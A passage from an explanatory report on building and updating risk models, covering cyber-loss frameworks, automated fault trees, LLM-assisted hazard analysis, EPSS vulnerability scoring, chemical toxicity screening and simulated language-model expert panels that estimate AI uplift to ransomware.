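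The assessor must also decide how methods combine within a tactic. Suppose two ways of getting into a network succeed independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. If the attacker needs both, the probability of success is 0.2. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. If the attacker has time for only one and picks the better, it is 0.5. Assessors with the same list and estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 3.5 on this tactic alone.

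For losses, many companies already use a standard breakdown called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Like the cyber models, it separates the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the size of the loss. It also divides the loss into six kinds: lost production, response costs, equipment replacement, fines and legal judgements, reputational damage and lost competitive advantage. Assessors can use this list to check for costs that are easy to forget.

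Jackson and colleagues warn that FAIR and ATT&CK were designed with human attackers in mind, whose abilities change fairly slowly. Neither framework describes how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible, which an AI risk model has to estimate. An institution can use them for the parts of the calculation they cover, but it has to supply the link between AI capabilities and attacks.

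Assessors can also share a baseline. A company needs to know how much damage cybercrime already does before it can say whether AI has raised that damage by 10% or 100%. Published estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews 27 of them and puts the total at about $500 billion a year. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses, including the cost of responding to attacks, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

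GovAI points out that some AI companies would add safeguards if their systems threatened to cause about $100 billion in damage, which is 20% of the baseline estimate of about $500 billion in cybercrime losses. But the 90% range for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the increase in cybercrime needed to cause that much extra damage could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The researchers scaled up victim surveys from Britain and the United States to the whole world, so if losses in those countries are unusual for their size, every company that adopts the baseline will misjudge the needed increase in the same direction.

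Shared parts also have to define damage the same way. GovAI's $500 billion figure excludes damage to reputation and stolen intellectual property because they are hard to measure, but a FAIR analysis may include both. A company that included them in a FAIR estimate of its AI system's extra damage and then divided by GovAI's figure would overstate the percentage increase, even if both figures were correct by their own definitions.

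Model parts are easier to share in cybersecurity than in other areas of AI risk, because defenders have recorded many attacks and largely agree on names for the stages of an attack. No similarly accepted list of stages exists for harmful manipulation or loss of control over AI systems. Researchers have described stages in the development of a biological weapon, but they have few real attacks to compare them with. Murray and colleagues intend their method for all of these risks and expect it to need changes for some of them.

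A regulator could prescribe a list of steps that might lead to loss of control of an AI system, much as the Dutch authorities prescribed which accidents chemical sites had to assess. Developers' estimates would become easier to compare, and reviewers would have less to check. But the Dutch list covered types of equipment that had been failing for decades, whereas there are few recorded cases of AI systems escaping control. It would therefore be hard to tell which steps the AI list had missed, and developers who had to follow it would have little reason to look for them.

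## Automating the building and updating of risk models

Standard parts reduce the work of building a risk model, but someone still has to assemble them and update the model when the system changes. Software can do some of this work. Existing programs build fault trees from engineering diagrams, suggest hazards, score hundreds of thousands of software flaws every day, and estimate safe doses for chemicals that nobody has tested on animals.

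### Fault trees from design models

Engineers often use modelling software to design a ship or a plant as a diagram of components and the flows between them. HiP-HOPS, a program from the University of Hull, turns such a diagram into fault trees. *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, by Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, describes a process in which people do most of the first step and the program does the rest.

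In the first step, an engineer annotates each component with the ways it can fail. The annotation links every failure at the component's output to the internal faults or bad inputs that would cause it. Most output failures fall into three classes: the component provides no output when it should, provides output when it shouldn't, or provides output in the wrong amount or at the wrong time. The engineer can also enter failure and repair rates.

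Take an invented cooling system with three components, a power supply and two pumps, either of which can deliver enough water alone. The annotations are:

- power supply: no power if the supply fails (probability 0.001);
- pump A: no water if the pump breaks (0.01) or receives no power;
- pump B: no water if the pump breaks (0.01) or receives no power;
- system outlet: no water if neither pump delivers any.

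The program starts from the failure of interest, no water at the outlet, and follows the connections backward. The outlet's annotation becomes an AND gate with one branch for each pump. Pump A's annotation becomes an OR gate, and its "no power" input leads along the cable to the power supply, where the branch ends. Pump B's branch ends at the same supply. If P, A and B stand for the failures of the supply and the two pumps, the tree is

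no water = (A or P) and (B or P).

The program then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (2015) defines a cut set as a collection of component failures that could lead to a system failure. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a cut set. Multiplying out the brackets gives four cut sets: A with B, A with P, B with P, and P alone. Since P is enough by itself, the program deletes the two larger sets that contain it. The minimal cut sets are P alone and A with B, and the probability of losing the water is

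0.001 + (0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011.

Each branch of the original tree has a probability of about 0.011. Multiplying the two branches' probabilities without doing the reduction gives 0.00012, a ninth of the correct value, because this counts the single power supply as two independent ones. The error is obvious with three components, but an analyst could easily miss it in a tree with hundreds of branches.

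Papadopoulos and colleagues report that HiP-HOPS can usually analyse complex models with thousands of failure modes in a few seconds. Engineers who build fault trees by hand often do so only once or twice in a system's life, so they may not learn how a design change affects safety until much later. With an annotated model, they can repeat the analysis after every change.

Programs can also compare far more designs than a person can. In a simplified fuel system for a cargo ship, each of nine components could have no spare, one or two, giving 3⁹ = 19,683 possible designs. A designer compared 12 of them. An automatic search using HiP-HOPS found a design whose components cost 4% less, although the fuel system would be unavailable about three times as often. The researchers still considered it better value after weighing the cost of components against the expected cost of losing the ship. The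 user must supply the ship's value, and a higher value could have reversed the choice.

Papadopoulos and colleagues concede that annotation can be time-consuming. If a system has 500 components and each takes half an hour, annotation takes 250 hours. The annotations for a component such as a valve refer only to its own faults, inputs and outputs, so engineers can store them in a library and reuse them. If the 500 components are of only 40 types, annotation takes 20 hours, plus the time to check that each stored annotation and failure rate suits its new surroundings.

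Software can also write some annotations. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes a test on an industrial safety system. A program generated the failure data for the inputs and passed them to HiP-HOPS, while the researchers entered by hand the data for the processor and the final elements, such as valves. The results matched those of a reference model in a different program.

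AltaRica, a modelling language, can avoid much of this annotation. The engineer describes how the system behaves, using a library of components where one exists, and software introduces faults and works out their effects. This suits systems in which the order of events matters, such as a backup that starts only after the main pump has stopped. But the number of combinations to try grows quickly. A system with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it usually impractical to go beyond pairs with such methods, though they developed HiP-HOPS and so have an interest in the comparison.

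Automatic tracing also misses any connection that the model leaves out. The 1975 Browns Ferry fire damaged cables that served several safety systems, and a diagram of pumps and pipes would not show that those cables shared a space. HiP-HOPS lets an engineer annotate a whole subsystem with a shared cause of failure, such as electromagnetic interference, but the engineer must identify that cause.

### Hazard lists from language models

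Engineers have several procedures for thinking of such causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. With 40 sections, four quantities per section and five guide words, the team has 800 questions to discuss. At three minutes per question, a team of six would spend 240 person-hours.

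Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on how a system is controlled instead of on its components. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then asks how each control action could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or lasts the wrong length of time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI and cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. If they had done the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

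In both procedures, the analyst answers the same questions about one element after another, and a language model can draft all the answers in minutes. In 2023, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber tried this with ChatGPT on three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and concluded that it might be useful to human analysts. The same year, Yi Qi and co-authors used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts if used with a carefully designed procedure. Both studies used language models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to how many hazards current models would miss.

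*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) extends the language model's role from completing an analysis to managing and tracing it as well. Tracing could be as useful as producing the first draft, because when a design changes, someone has to find every hazard and safeguard that depended on the old version.

It is hard to measure how well a language model identifies hazards, because the expert list used for comparison may be incomplete. Suppose experts list 40 hazards for a plant and a language model lists 100, of which 30 match the experts' list. The model has found 75% of the experts' hazards. If a reviewer then decides that 20 of the model's other 70 items are real hazards the experts missed, there are 60 known hazards, of which the model found 50 and the experts found 40. The remaining 50 items on the model's list are false. Counting every item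 missing from the experts' list as an error would put the share of false items at 70% instead of 50%.

Checking the 100 suggestions also takes a reviewer about 17 hours, at ten minutes an item. If the experts needed 30 hours to make their own list, using the language model saves nearly half the time. If they needed 15 hours, it saves none, although it may still be worth using for the extra 20 hazards.

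A reviewer who sees only the language model's list can remove the 50 false items but can't easily notice the 10 hazards it missed. An omitted hazard counts as zero in the total risk, so omissions are the more dangerous error. One safeguard is to have an expert list the hazards for at least a sample of the system before seeing the model's list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is about language-model hazard analysis that validates itself, which could further reduce the human work. However, a model that misses a hazard when writing the list may miss it again when checking the list.

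### A score for every published software flaw

Omissions are much less of a problem when someone else maintains the list. Each year, software companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit), and each receives a public identification number. Companies have to choose which to fix first. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which companies fixed only about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a typical month.

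Many organizations choose which vulnerabilities to fix first by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each one from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes the EPSS scores for free. Version 5, the current one, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 26,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, to assess them all once.

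The third version, described by Jacobs and colleagues, used 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, most of them about which company made the software. Others included the type of flaw, its age, its CVSS ratings, how often people had mentioned it on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. To learn which facts mattered, the developers used records from security companies and volunteer organisations that monitor networks around the world for attacks. Over six and a half years, these records contained 6.4 million observations, each showing that somebody tried to exploit a particular vulnerability on a particular day.

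The prediction program uses many decision trees, each sorting vulnerabilities by a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is available. The computer builds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. For the final test, the developers trained the program on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every vulnerability as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days.

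Precision is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit, and recall is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that had been flagged. At the cut-off that best balanced the two, a score of 36%, the program had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%. CVSS at its best cut-off flagged four times as many vulnerabilities, but its precision was 6.5% and its recall 32.3%.

The scores were also well calibrated. Jacobs and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0162, which they call very low. Errors tend to be low when the predicted event is rare, so comparing the error with a simple baseline shows the program's skill better than the raw figure does. Attackers exploited about 4% of all vulnerabilities that month, so giving every vulnerability a 4% chance would have produced an error of about 0.04. The program's error was less than half that.

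Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes the version released in March 2025, which added records of malware and attacks detected on individual computers. Fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more, 121,000 of about 239,000 (50.7%), would have covered 74.6% of those exploited in the next 30 days. With EPSS, fixing about 14,300 (6%) would have covered roughly the same share, with a precision of 47%. The third version's precision was 78.5%, but the outcome data and the cut-off both changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that the program got worse.

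Empirical Security gives a single measure of how well the program's fifth version ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. On data from 4 May 2026, the fourth version scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633. The announcement does not give precision and recall at any cut-off. The company builds the program and sells support for it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

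Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the fourth version independently. They used each scoring system to select 5% of new vulnerabilities 30 days after publication, then counted how many of these the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days.

| Test | Selection rule | Share selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
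| Jacobs and colleagues, version 3, December 2022 | EPSS of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Same test | CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Empirical Security, version 4, at release | EPSS, matched to the recall of CVSS | 6% | 47% | about 75% |
| Same test | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, version 4, flaws published March–December 2025 | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 0.83% | 40% (16 of 40) |
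| Same test | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 0.26% | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, version 4, flaws published January–March 2026 | Top 5% by EPSS | 5% | 0.40% | 27% (3 of 11) |
| Same test | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 0.53% | 36% (4 of 11) |

Precision in the independent test was very low, and even a perfect selection would have reached only 2.1% for the 2025 flaws, because at most 40 of the 1,919 selected vulnerabilities could have been in the catalogue. The catalogue is much narrower than the records used to train EPSS. In December 2022, it covered only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. Choosing 5% at random would have caught about two of the 40. EPSS caught eight times as many, and CVSS two and a half times as many.

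The 2026 result is less clear. In the CVSS ranking, 1,434 vulnerabilities tied at 9.8 for the last 589 places, and Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published earliest. Other choices among the tied vulnerabilities would have caught from one to five of the 11. With so few cases, the test can't show which system was better that quarter. In both periods, more than half of the vulnerabilities that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

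EPSS works as well as it does because its developers find out within a month whether each forecast was right. They can learn from thousands of exploited vulnerabilities and many more that attackers ignored. The ransomware panel in Murray and colleagues' study had no outcomes to learn from, because it had to estimate what criminals would do with AI systems that did not yet exist.

The exploitation records used to train EPSS are incomplete. The monitoring equipment detects only attacks that someone has written a rule for, and it covers public-facing networks better than medical devices or industrial controls. If attackers exploit a flaw only where nobody is monitoring, EPSS is trained on data that counts the flaw as unexploited. Some inputs can also be manipulated. The third version of EPSS counted Twitter mentions without filtering out automated posts, so someone could have influenced a score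 with a network of fake accounts.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not publish the data, trained model or source code behind its forecasts, though the developers have described their general methods. A company can check the forecasts by measuring how often flaws with a score of 10% are exploited, but it may not be able to find out why a particular flaw has that score.

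An EPSS score is also only one parameter of a risk model, the probability that monitoring equipment somewhere will record an attempt to exploit the flaw, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A company still has to work out whether it uses the software, whether attackers can reach it and what a break-in would cost. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining the scores to find the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a given computer. With 20 independent flaws at 2% each, the result is 33%, but this is the chance that attackers will try at least one of those flaws somewhere in the world, which may be far higher than the chance that they will attack this computer.

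### Provisional limits for untested chemicals

Toxicologists can't collect outcomes quickly, because a chemical may take years to cause an illness and doctors can seldom trace the illness to a single substance. They have therefore developed substitutes for long animal studies to assess the tens of thousands of chemicals in the EPA's backlog.

One substitute is to test chemicals on human or animal cells, or on isolated proteins. Robots add each chemical at several concentrations to small wells containing the cells or proteins, and instruments record the lowest concentration that causes a response. The EPA began a large programme of such tests, ToxCast, in 2007, and it has since covered thousands of chemicals.

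The analyst then has to turn a concentration in a well into a dose for a person. Suppose cells respond at 3 micromoles per litre. A model of how the body absorbs and removes the chemical predicts that someone who takes in 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day will have 1.5 micromoles per litre in their blood. The dose that would bring the blood to the concentration at which cells respond is

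3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 milligrams per kilogram a day.

The analyst can divide this dose by safety factors to get a provisional limit, or compare it with people's actual intake. If the highest intake is 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram a day, the margin is 10,000 and the chemical is probably a low priority.

Another substitute is software that predicts an untested chemical's toxicity, without laboratory work, from the structural features it shares with chemicals that toxicologists have already studied. This costs almost nothing per chemical, but the prediction is unreliable if the data include no similar chemicals.

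In 2020 Katie Paul Friedman of the EPA and co-authors compared doses from cell tests with doses from animal studies for 448 chemicals. For 89% of them, the dose from cell tests was lower, so a limit derived from it would have been at least as cautious. A typical dose from cell tests was about a hundred times lower than the dose from animal studies, so such doses are more useful for screening than for estimating how many people a chemical will harm.

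For the other 48 chemicals, the animal studies found effects at lower doses than the cell tests did, though usually by less than a factor of ten. Organophosphate and carbamate insecticides were overrepresented among them, possibly because the liver converts some of these insecticides into more toxic substances, and simple cell tests may not reproduce that conversion. If the same proportion, 48 of 448, held for all 42,000 chemicals in active use, cell tests would be insufficiently cautious for about 4,500 of them. The 448 were not a random sample, so the true number could be quite different.

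Regulators have mostly used these methods to decide which chemicals need more study, or when they would otherwise have no data. American companies don't have to run a standard set of toxicity tests before they submit a new chemical for review, so EPA staff have long relied on the chemical's structure and on data about similar chemicals. Since 2015 the agency has also accepted a combination of cell tests in place of some older tests for chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen.

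In 2024 the EPA introduced a method that falls between a cell test and a long animal study. Laboratory staff give rats a chemical for five days, and the assessor derives a limit from the lowest dose that changes the rats' gene activity. The EPA aimed to complete each assessment in less than a year. The agency's Office of Research and Development created both this method and ToxCast, but in 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the office. People still have to maintain automated tests, add new chemicals and judge what a response in a cell means for a person.

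### Models that stay up to date

Automation can also keep an existing model useful for longer. Nuclear plants have done this the longest. Since 2000 the NRC has required their owners to assess, before starting planned maintenance, how much it will increase the risk. Many plants use a program called a risk monitor, which contains the plant's fault trees and recalculates the risk when an operator enters which equipment is out of service.

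The cooling system with two pumps shows the effect. When everything is available, the probability of losing the water is 0.0011. If a technician takes pump A apart for repair, its failure probability becomes 1, and the result rises to

0.001 + (0.999 × 1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011,

or ten times as much. The operator may decide to postpone work on the power supply until the pump is back. Nobody has to consult an expert or redraw the tree, because only the state of one component has changed.

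Updating a failure rate takes more care because someone has to decide whether each event counts as a failure. If a pump starts ten seconds late, one engineer may record a failure and another a success. Once an event is classified, a program can add it to the plant's record and recalculate the rate with Bayes' theorem. Even a well-organised industry may be slow to update its rates. The NRC's plant models, for example, contained outdated failure rates before 2007.

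Changes to the structure of a model need the most human work. The American standard for nuclear risk assessment requires a new peer review for an upgrade to a model, such as a new method or a significantly wider scope, but not for routine maintenance. This division is sensible because reviewing every changed failure rate would take time that reviewers need for new scenarios.

EPSS has a similar division. FIRST publishes new scores every day, and customers of Empirical Security can get them every hour. In an example from Martinuz and Ceravolo, the score of a vulnerability published on 19 December 2025 rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days, and the vulnerability entered the government's catalogue in March. But Empirical Security reports that the third version of the program that calculates the scores gradually became slightly less accurate over its two years of use, and each new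 version has required months of work by people who choose the data, repair broken feeds and test the result.

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to update their risk models with capability evaluations, incidents and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Jackson and colleagues note that a Bayesian network is well suited to this because it automatically revises the probabilities of its other variables when given new evidence about one. A developer could connect such a network to its test results and get a new estimate within minutes of each test.

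Updating a model's estimates quickly does not correct a scenario that is out of date. If criminals stop encrypting files and rely on theft alone, as Cl0p increasingly does, daily data on encryption would make the ransomware model more precise about a step that matters less. The estimated risk might fall while the criminals' income from stolen files rises. Someone has to compare recent attacks with the scenario regularly and decide whether it still describes them.

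### Review as the slow step

People still have to check the output of these programs. Suppose an assessment takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of review. Even if software did everything else instantly, the same staff could complete at most five times as many assessments. The gain may be smaller, because automation can add to the work of review. If a language model generates a list of 100 hazards where experts would have listed 40, the reviewer has more to read, and many of the items are plausible but wrong.

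EPSS avoids most of this work because nobody has to examine its 318,000 scores one by one. Its developers can take all the flaws that scored about 10%, check whether attackers exploited about 10% of them, and look for the cause when the two figures differ. Chemists can do something similar for chemicals with good animal data, though animal studies are only a guide to effects on people. Reviewers can't check models of rare accidents this way, so they have to judge each model by its structure and inputs.

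Automatically generated fault trees are easier to review than most models. The program applies the same rules everywhere, so the reviewer can concentrate on the annotations and on whether the diagram matches the real system. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that trees built by hand often depend on assumptions the analyst never wrote down. Once a reviewer has approved the annotation for a valve, later reviewers need only check that it suits the new system.

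AI developers can use this approach for only part of an AI system. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no complete blueprint of an AI model's internal logic, because training fits its internal structure to data. Engineers could still annotate the ordinary software around the model, such as permission checks, activity logs and shutdown controls. A fault tree might then show that two safeguards depend on the same server. But no diagram can show how often the model will attempt something those safeguards have to stop. There are too few recorded cases to estimate that frequency as EPSS estimates attacks, so assessors still depend on expert judgement for it.

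## How a simulated expert panel works

A simulated expert panel replaces the people who supply such judgements with several instances of a language model, which are separate conversations with the same program. The analyst gives each instance a persona and combines their estimates. Two teams have described their designs in enough detail for others to rebuild them. Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi method almost step by step, while Murray and colleagues leave out the exchange between panelists and put more work into each estimate.

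### A Delphi study run by language models

Lorenz and Fritz call their design Scalable Delphi. A person writes the question, assembles the evidence and chooses the personas. Instances of a language model do everything else, including the facilitator's job.

The panel estimates one quantity under stated conditions. In one example, the quantity was how likely attackers are to develop working malware if a given hacking exercise is the hardest one their AI system can solve. As evidence, the panel received a description of the exercise and a success rate of 25% without AI.

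The cybersecurity panel has five personas: a defender with ten years in a security operations centre, a specialist who takes malware apart, a researcher in AI security, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona approaches a problem differently. The defender, for instance, looks for points where someone would detect the attack, and the intelligence analyst relies on how attackers have behaved in the past.

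The estimate of panelist *j* in round *r* is

*q̂*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = *M*(*Q*, *E*, *π*ⱼ, *F*⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾).

*M* is the language model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence and *π*ⱼ the panelist's persona. *F*⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ is the feedback from the previous round, which is empty in round one. All panelists have the same *M*, *Q* and *E*, so their first-round answers can differ only because of their personas and randomness in the model's output.

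In the first round, each panelist gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the other answers. Another instance, the mediator, receives these answers without names. It summarises the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement. Its instructions forbid it to recommend a value. The panelists read the summary, then revise or confirm their estimates and briefly explain why.

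The analyst then combines the final answers. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for most single numbers and the median when a few answers are much higher than the rest. For the three people who put the tank detector's failure probability at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is 0.15 and the median is 0.1. When panelists give several percentiles instead of one number, Lorenz and Fritz average their distributions with equal weights.

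The analyst also has to decide whether panelists should see their own earlier answers when answering a new question. Seeing them helps keep related estimates consistent, as memory does for human experts, but hiding them prevents an early mistake from affecting later answers.

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the choice of persona affected the estimates less than the choice of language model. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware test, they replaced the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", personas skilled in probability but without a specialty, and the panel's estimates changed by only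 two or three points. An analyst who wants a wider range of opinion should probably add another language model before adding more personas.

### A longer prompt and a single round

Murray and colleagues built their estimator, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in the nine cyber models. Each question depends on a benchmark task, but the published description may be only a sentence long. They therefore first prompt Claude to identify which skills the task requires, how difficult it is, what else an AI system that can solve it could probably do, and which simple problems would still be too hard for that system.

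The second prompt contains this analysis, profiles of the attacker and the target, and a description of one step of the attack. It asks for the average success rate at that step if the benchmark task is the hardest one the attacker's AI system can solve consistently. The instance has to work through five stages:

1. criticise the analysis and consider what it implies for this step of the attack;
2. set the lowest and highest plausible success rates;
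3. weigh the arguments and choose an estimate;
4. test the estimate by comparing it with the baseline, both as a ratio and as a difference, and by asking whether the result is realistic;
5. give a final estimate, a range, a level of confidence in the range and a short explanation.

Some of the standing instructions address known weaknesses in human forecasts. They tell the instance that it has been overconfident in the past and shouldn't favour round numbers. They also explain that the range should express uncertainty about the average success rate, not variation between attacks.

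An earlier study used 50 personas with brief descriptions, such as "macroeconomist". Murray and colleagues judged that 50 answers per estimate would take too much time and computation, so they wrote five more detailed personas with the help of a language model. One is a "red team operator", someone companies hire to attack their own systems, who is described as having worked with large companies, emphasizing stealth and judging methods by whether they work in practice. The team also set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1.0 to encourage variety.

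Murray and colleagues tried a second round, in which they combined the personas' estimates and asked for another set, but dropped it because the quality of the estimates did not change significantly. This is plausible, because human experts can learn new things from each other, whereas five instances of one language model have the same training. Lorenz and Fritz's mediator likewise narrowed the differences between personas but did little to reduce the larger differences between language models.

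A cybersecurity expert then reviewed all the uplift estimates for implausible values. Nine models with ten parameters each and five capability levels would have 450 average values. Checking each value for two minutes would take 15 hours, far less than the month of part-time work that a human panelist may spend on one model, but such a quick check would probably catch only large errors.

| | Lorenz and Fritz | Murray and colleagues |
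|---|---|---|
| Personas | Five, with a role, a background and an approach | Five, with more detailed profiles |
| Rounds | Two when repeating human studies, with a mediator's summary in between | One, after a separate analysis of the benchmark task |
| Aggregation | Mean, median or equally weighted distributions | Mean for a single figure; a mixture of the panelists' distributions in the simulation |
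| Human role | Prepare the question, evidence and personas | The same, plus one expert's review of the estimates |

Murray and colleagues showed their simulated experts one benchmark task at a time, whereas their human experts saw all five together. This may be why the simulated estimates sometimes fell as the task became harder. The estimates shouldn't fall, because the questions assume that an AI system that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier ones.

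### One parameter from prompt to risk model

One step in the ransomware model is "execution", in which the attacker gets malicious code to run on the victim's computers. The team put the baseline probability of success at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. Because the 50% baseline is below the 85% cut-off, the model needs an estimate for each level of AI capability.

Suppose the five personas answer 55%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 65% for one level. The mean is 60%, which the reviewer can compare with the baseline. The simulation also needs the uncertainty around each answer, so for each persona the team fits a beta distribution that peaks at the best guess and matches the stated range and confidence.

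Quantities such as the size of a ransom have no natural upper limit, so the team uses a related curve, the PERT distribution. A PERT curve with lower limit *a*, peak *m* and upper limit *b* has a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. With limits of $300,000 and $1.5 million and a peak at $600,000, the mean is $700,000. The mean is higher than the best guess of $600,000 because the curve extends further above that value than below it.

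The Monte Carlo simulation uses the set of distributions that matches the AI system's benchmark score. As with the human panel, each run picks one panelist at random, takes all its values from that panelist, and multiplies them to give the yearly loss.

The study's baseline figures show what one changed parameter does. They assume ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, and a ransom that 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000. Say that the remaining steps of the attack all succeed 10% of the time. With execution at 50%, there are

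10 × 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 100 successful attacks a year,

and the ransoms come to 100 × 0.3 × $550,000 = $16.5 million. If AI raises execution to 60%, there are 120 successful attacks and the ransoms come to $19.8 million. This leaves out the victims' recovery costs and any effect of AI on the other parameters.

### What a panel costs

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware elicitation with two language models. Each repetition took about 11 minutes and 100 calls, each consisting of one request to the model and its reply. A repetition cost $10.94 with GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Claude Opus 4.1. The two models processed similar amounts of text, so the difference in cost mostly reflects their developers' prices.

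Five panelists who each estimate ten parameters at five levels in two rounds produce 500 estimates. Each estimate costs about 2 cents with GPT-5.1 and 15 cents with Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $50 for human experts under the earlier assumptions about time and fees.

These prices cover only the final run. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $530 on all the experiments they report, or about $1,200 including preliminary and discarded runs. They also started from a study in which other people had already chosen the scenario, collected the baseline figures, selected the benchmark tasks and written the worksheets. A team assessing a new hazard would have to do this work itself, and then review the answers.

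At Lorenz and Fritz's prices, running a panel for each of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack would cost about $6,100 with GPT-5.1 or $42,300 with Claude Opus 4.1. But if preparation and review took 80 hours per combination, they would take 44,800 hours in all, or more than 22 years of full-time work for one person. The language model would then be a small part of the total cost, so there would be little reason to choose a cheap one or to run each panel only once.

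### Running a panel again

An analyst can change one thing about a simulated panel and restart it with no memory of the earlier run, whereas human experts who repeat a study remember their previous answers.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the effect of removing evidence. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores, with and without the agents' names and a description of the benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, the predictions were useless with neither. Adding the names produced most of the improvement, and the description alone made little difference, so the panel must have relied mainly on what the language model already knew about each agent.

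A simulated panelist's estimate may not show whether it draws on knowledge of AI systems. For one agent, a panelist that saw only anonymous scores chose 32.5% because this continued the pattern of the other numbers. When the prompt included the agents' names, the same persona used knowledge of AI systems to compare the agent with stronger and weaker ones, and chose about 30%.

An analyst can also reword a question that the simulated panel interprets differently from human experts. The ransomware worksheet gave the 30% payment rate and the $550,000 average payment, and asked about the ransom from successful attacks. The human experts estimated the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five simulated panelists on each language model instead started from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. For the easiest benchmark task, the median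 answers were $180,000 with GPT-5.1 and $175,000 with Claude Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning the models generate before answering, but Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations did not mention it. When they reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, both medians rose to $575,000.

The mediator made this error harder to see. One Claude Opus 4.1 panelist had read the question as intended and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was an outlier, far above the rest. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Analysts should keep the first-round answers, since an outlier may come from the only panelist who understood the question.

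Lorenz and Fritz could compare their results with a human panel, which most users of a simulated panel won't have. Such users could still have caught this error, because the estimates with AI assistance were far below the $550,000 baseline and one panelist in each group started with an answer about three times as high as the others.

New data is another reason to run a panel again. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, then added observations from after 2018. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Under high warming, the estimate for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new observations covered only a few years and differed from the earlier trend by a few tenths of a millimetre, which is within their margin of error. Such limited data probably should not lower an estimate for 2300 by 237 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz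 claim only that a panel can take in new evidence, not that the size of the change is right.

A changed answer may also be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An analyst can measure this variation by running the unchanged question several times. If those answers vary by five points, a three-point shift after new evidence could easily be chance. Ten repetitions of the whole ransomware elicitation would cost about $109, at $10.94 per run.

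### Using language models to write priors

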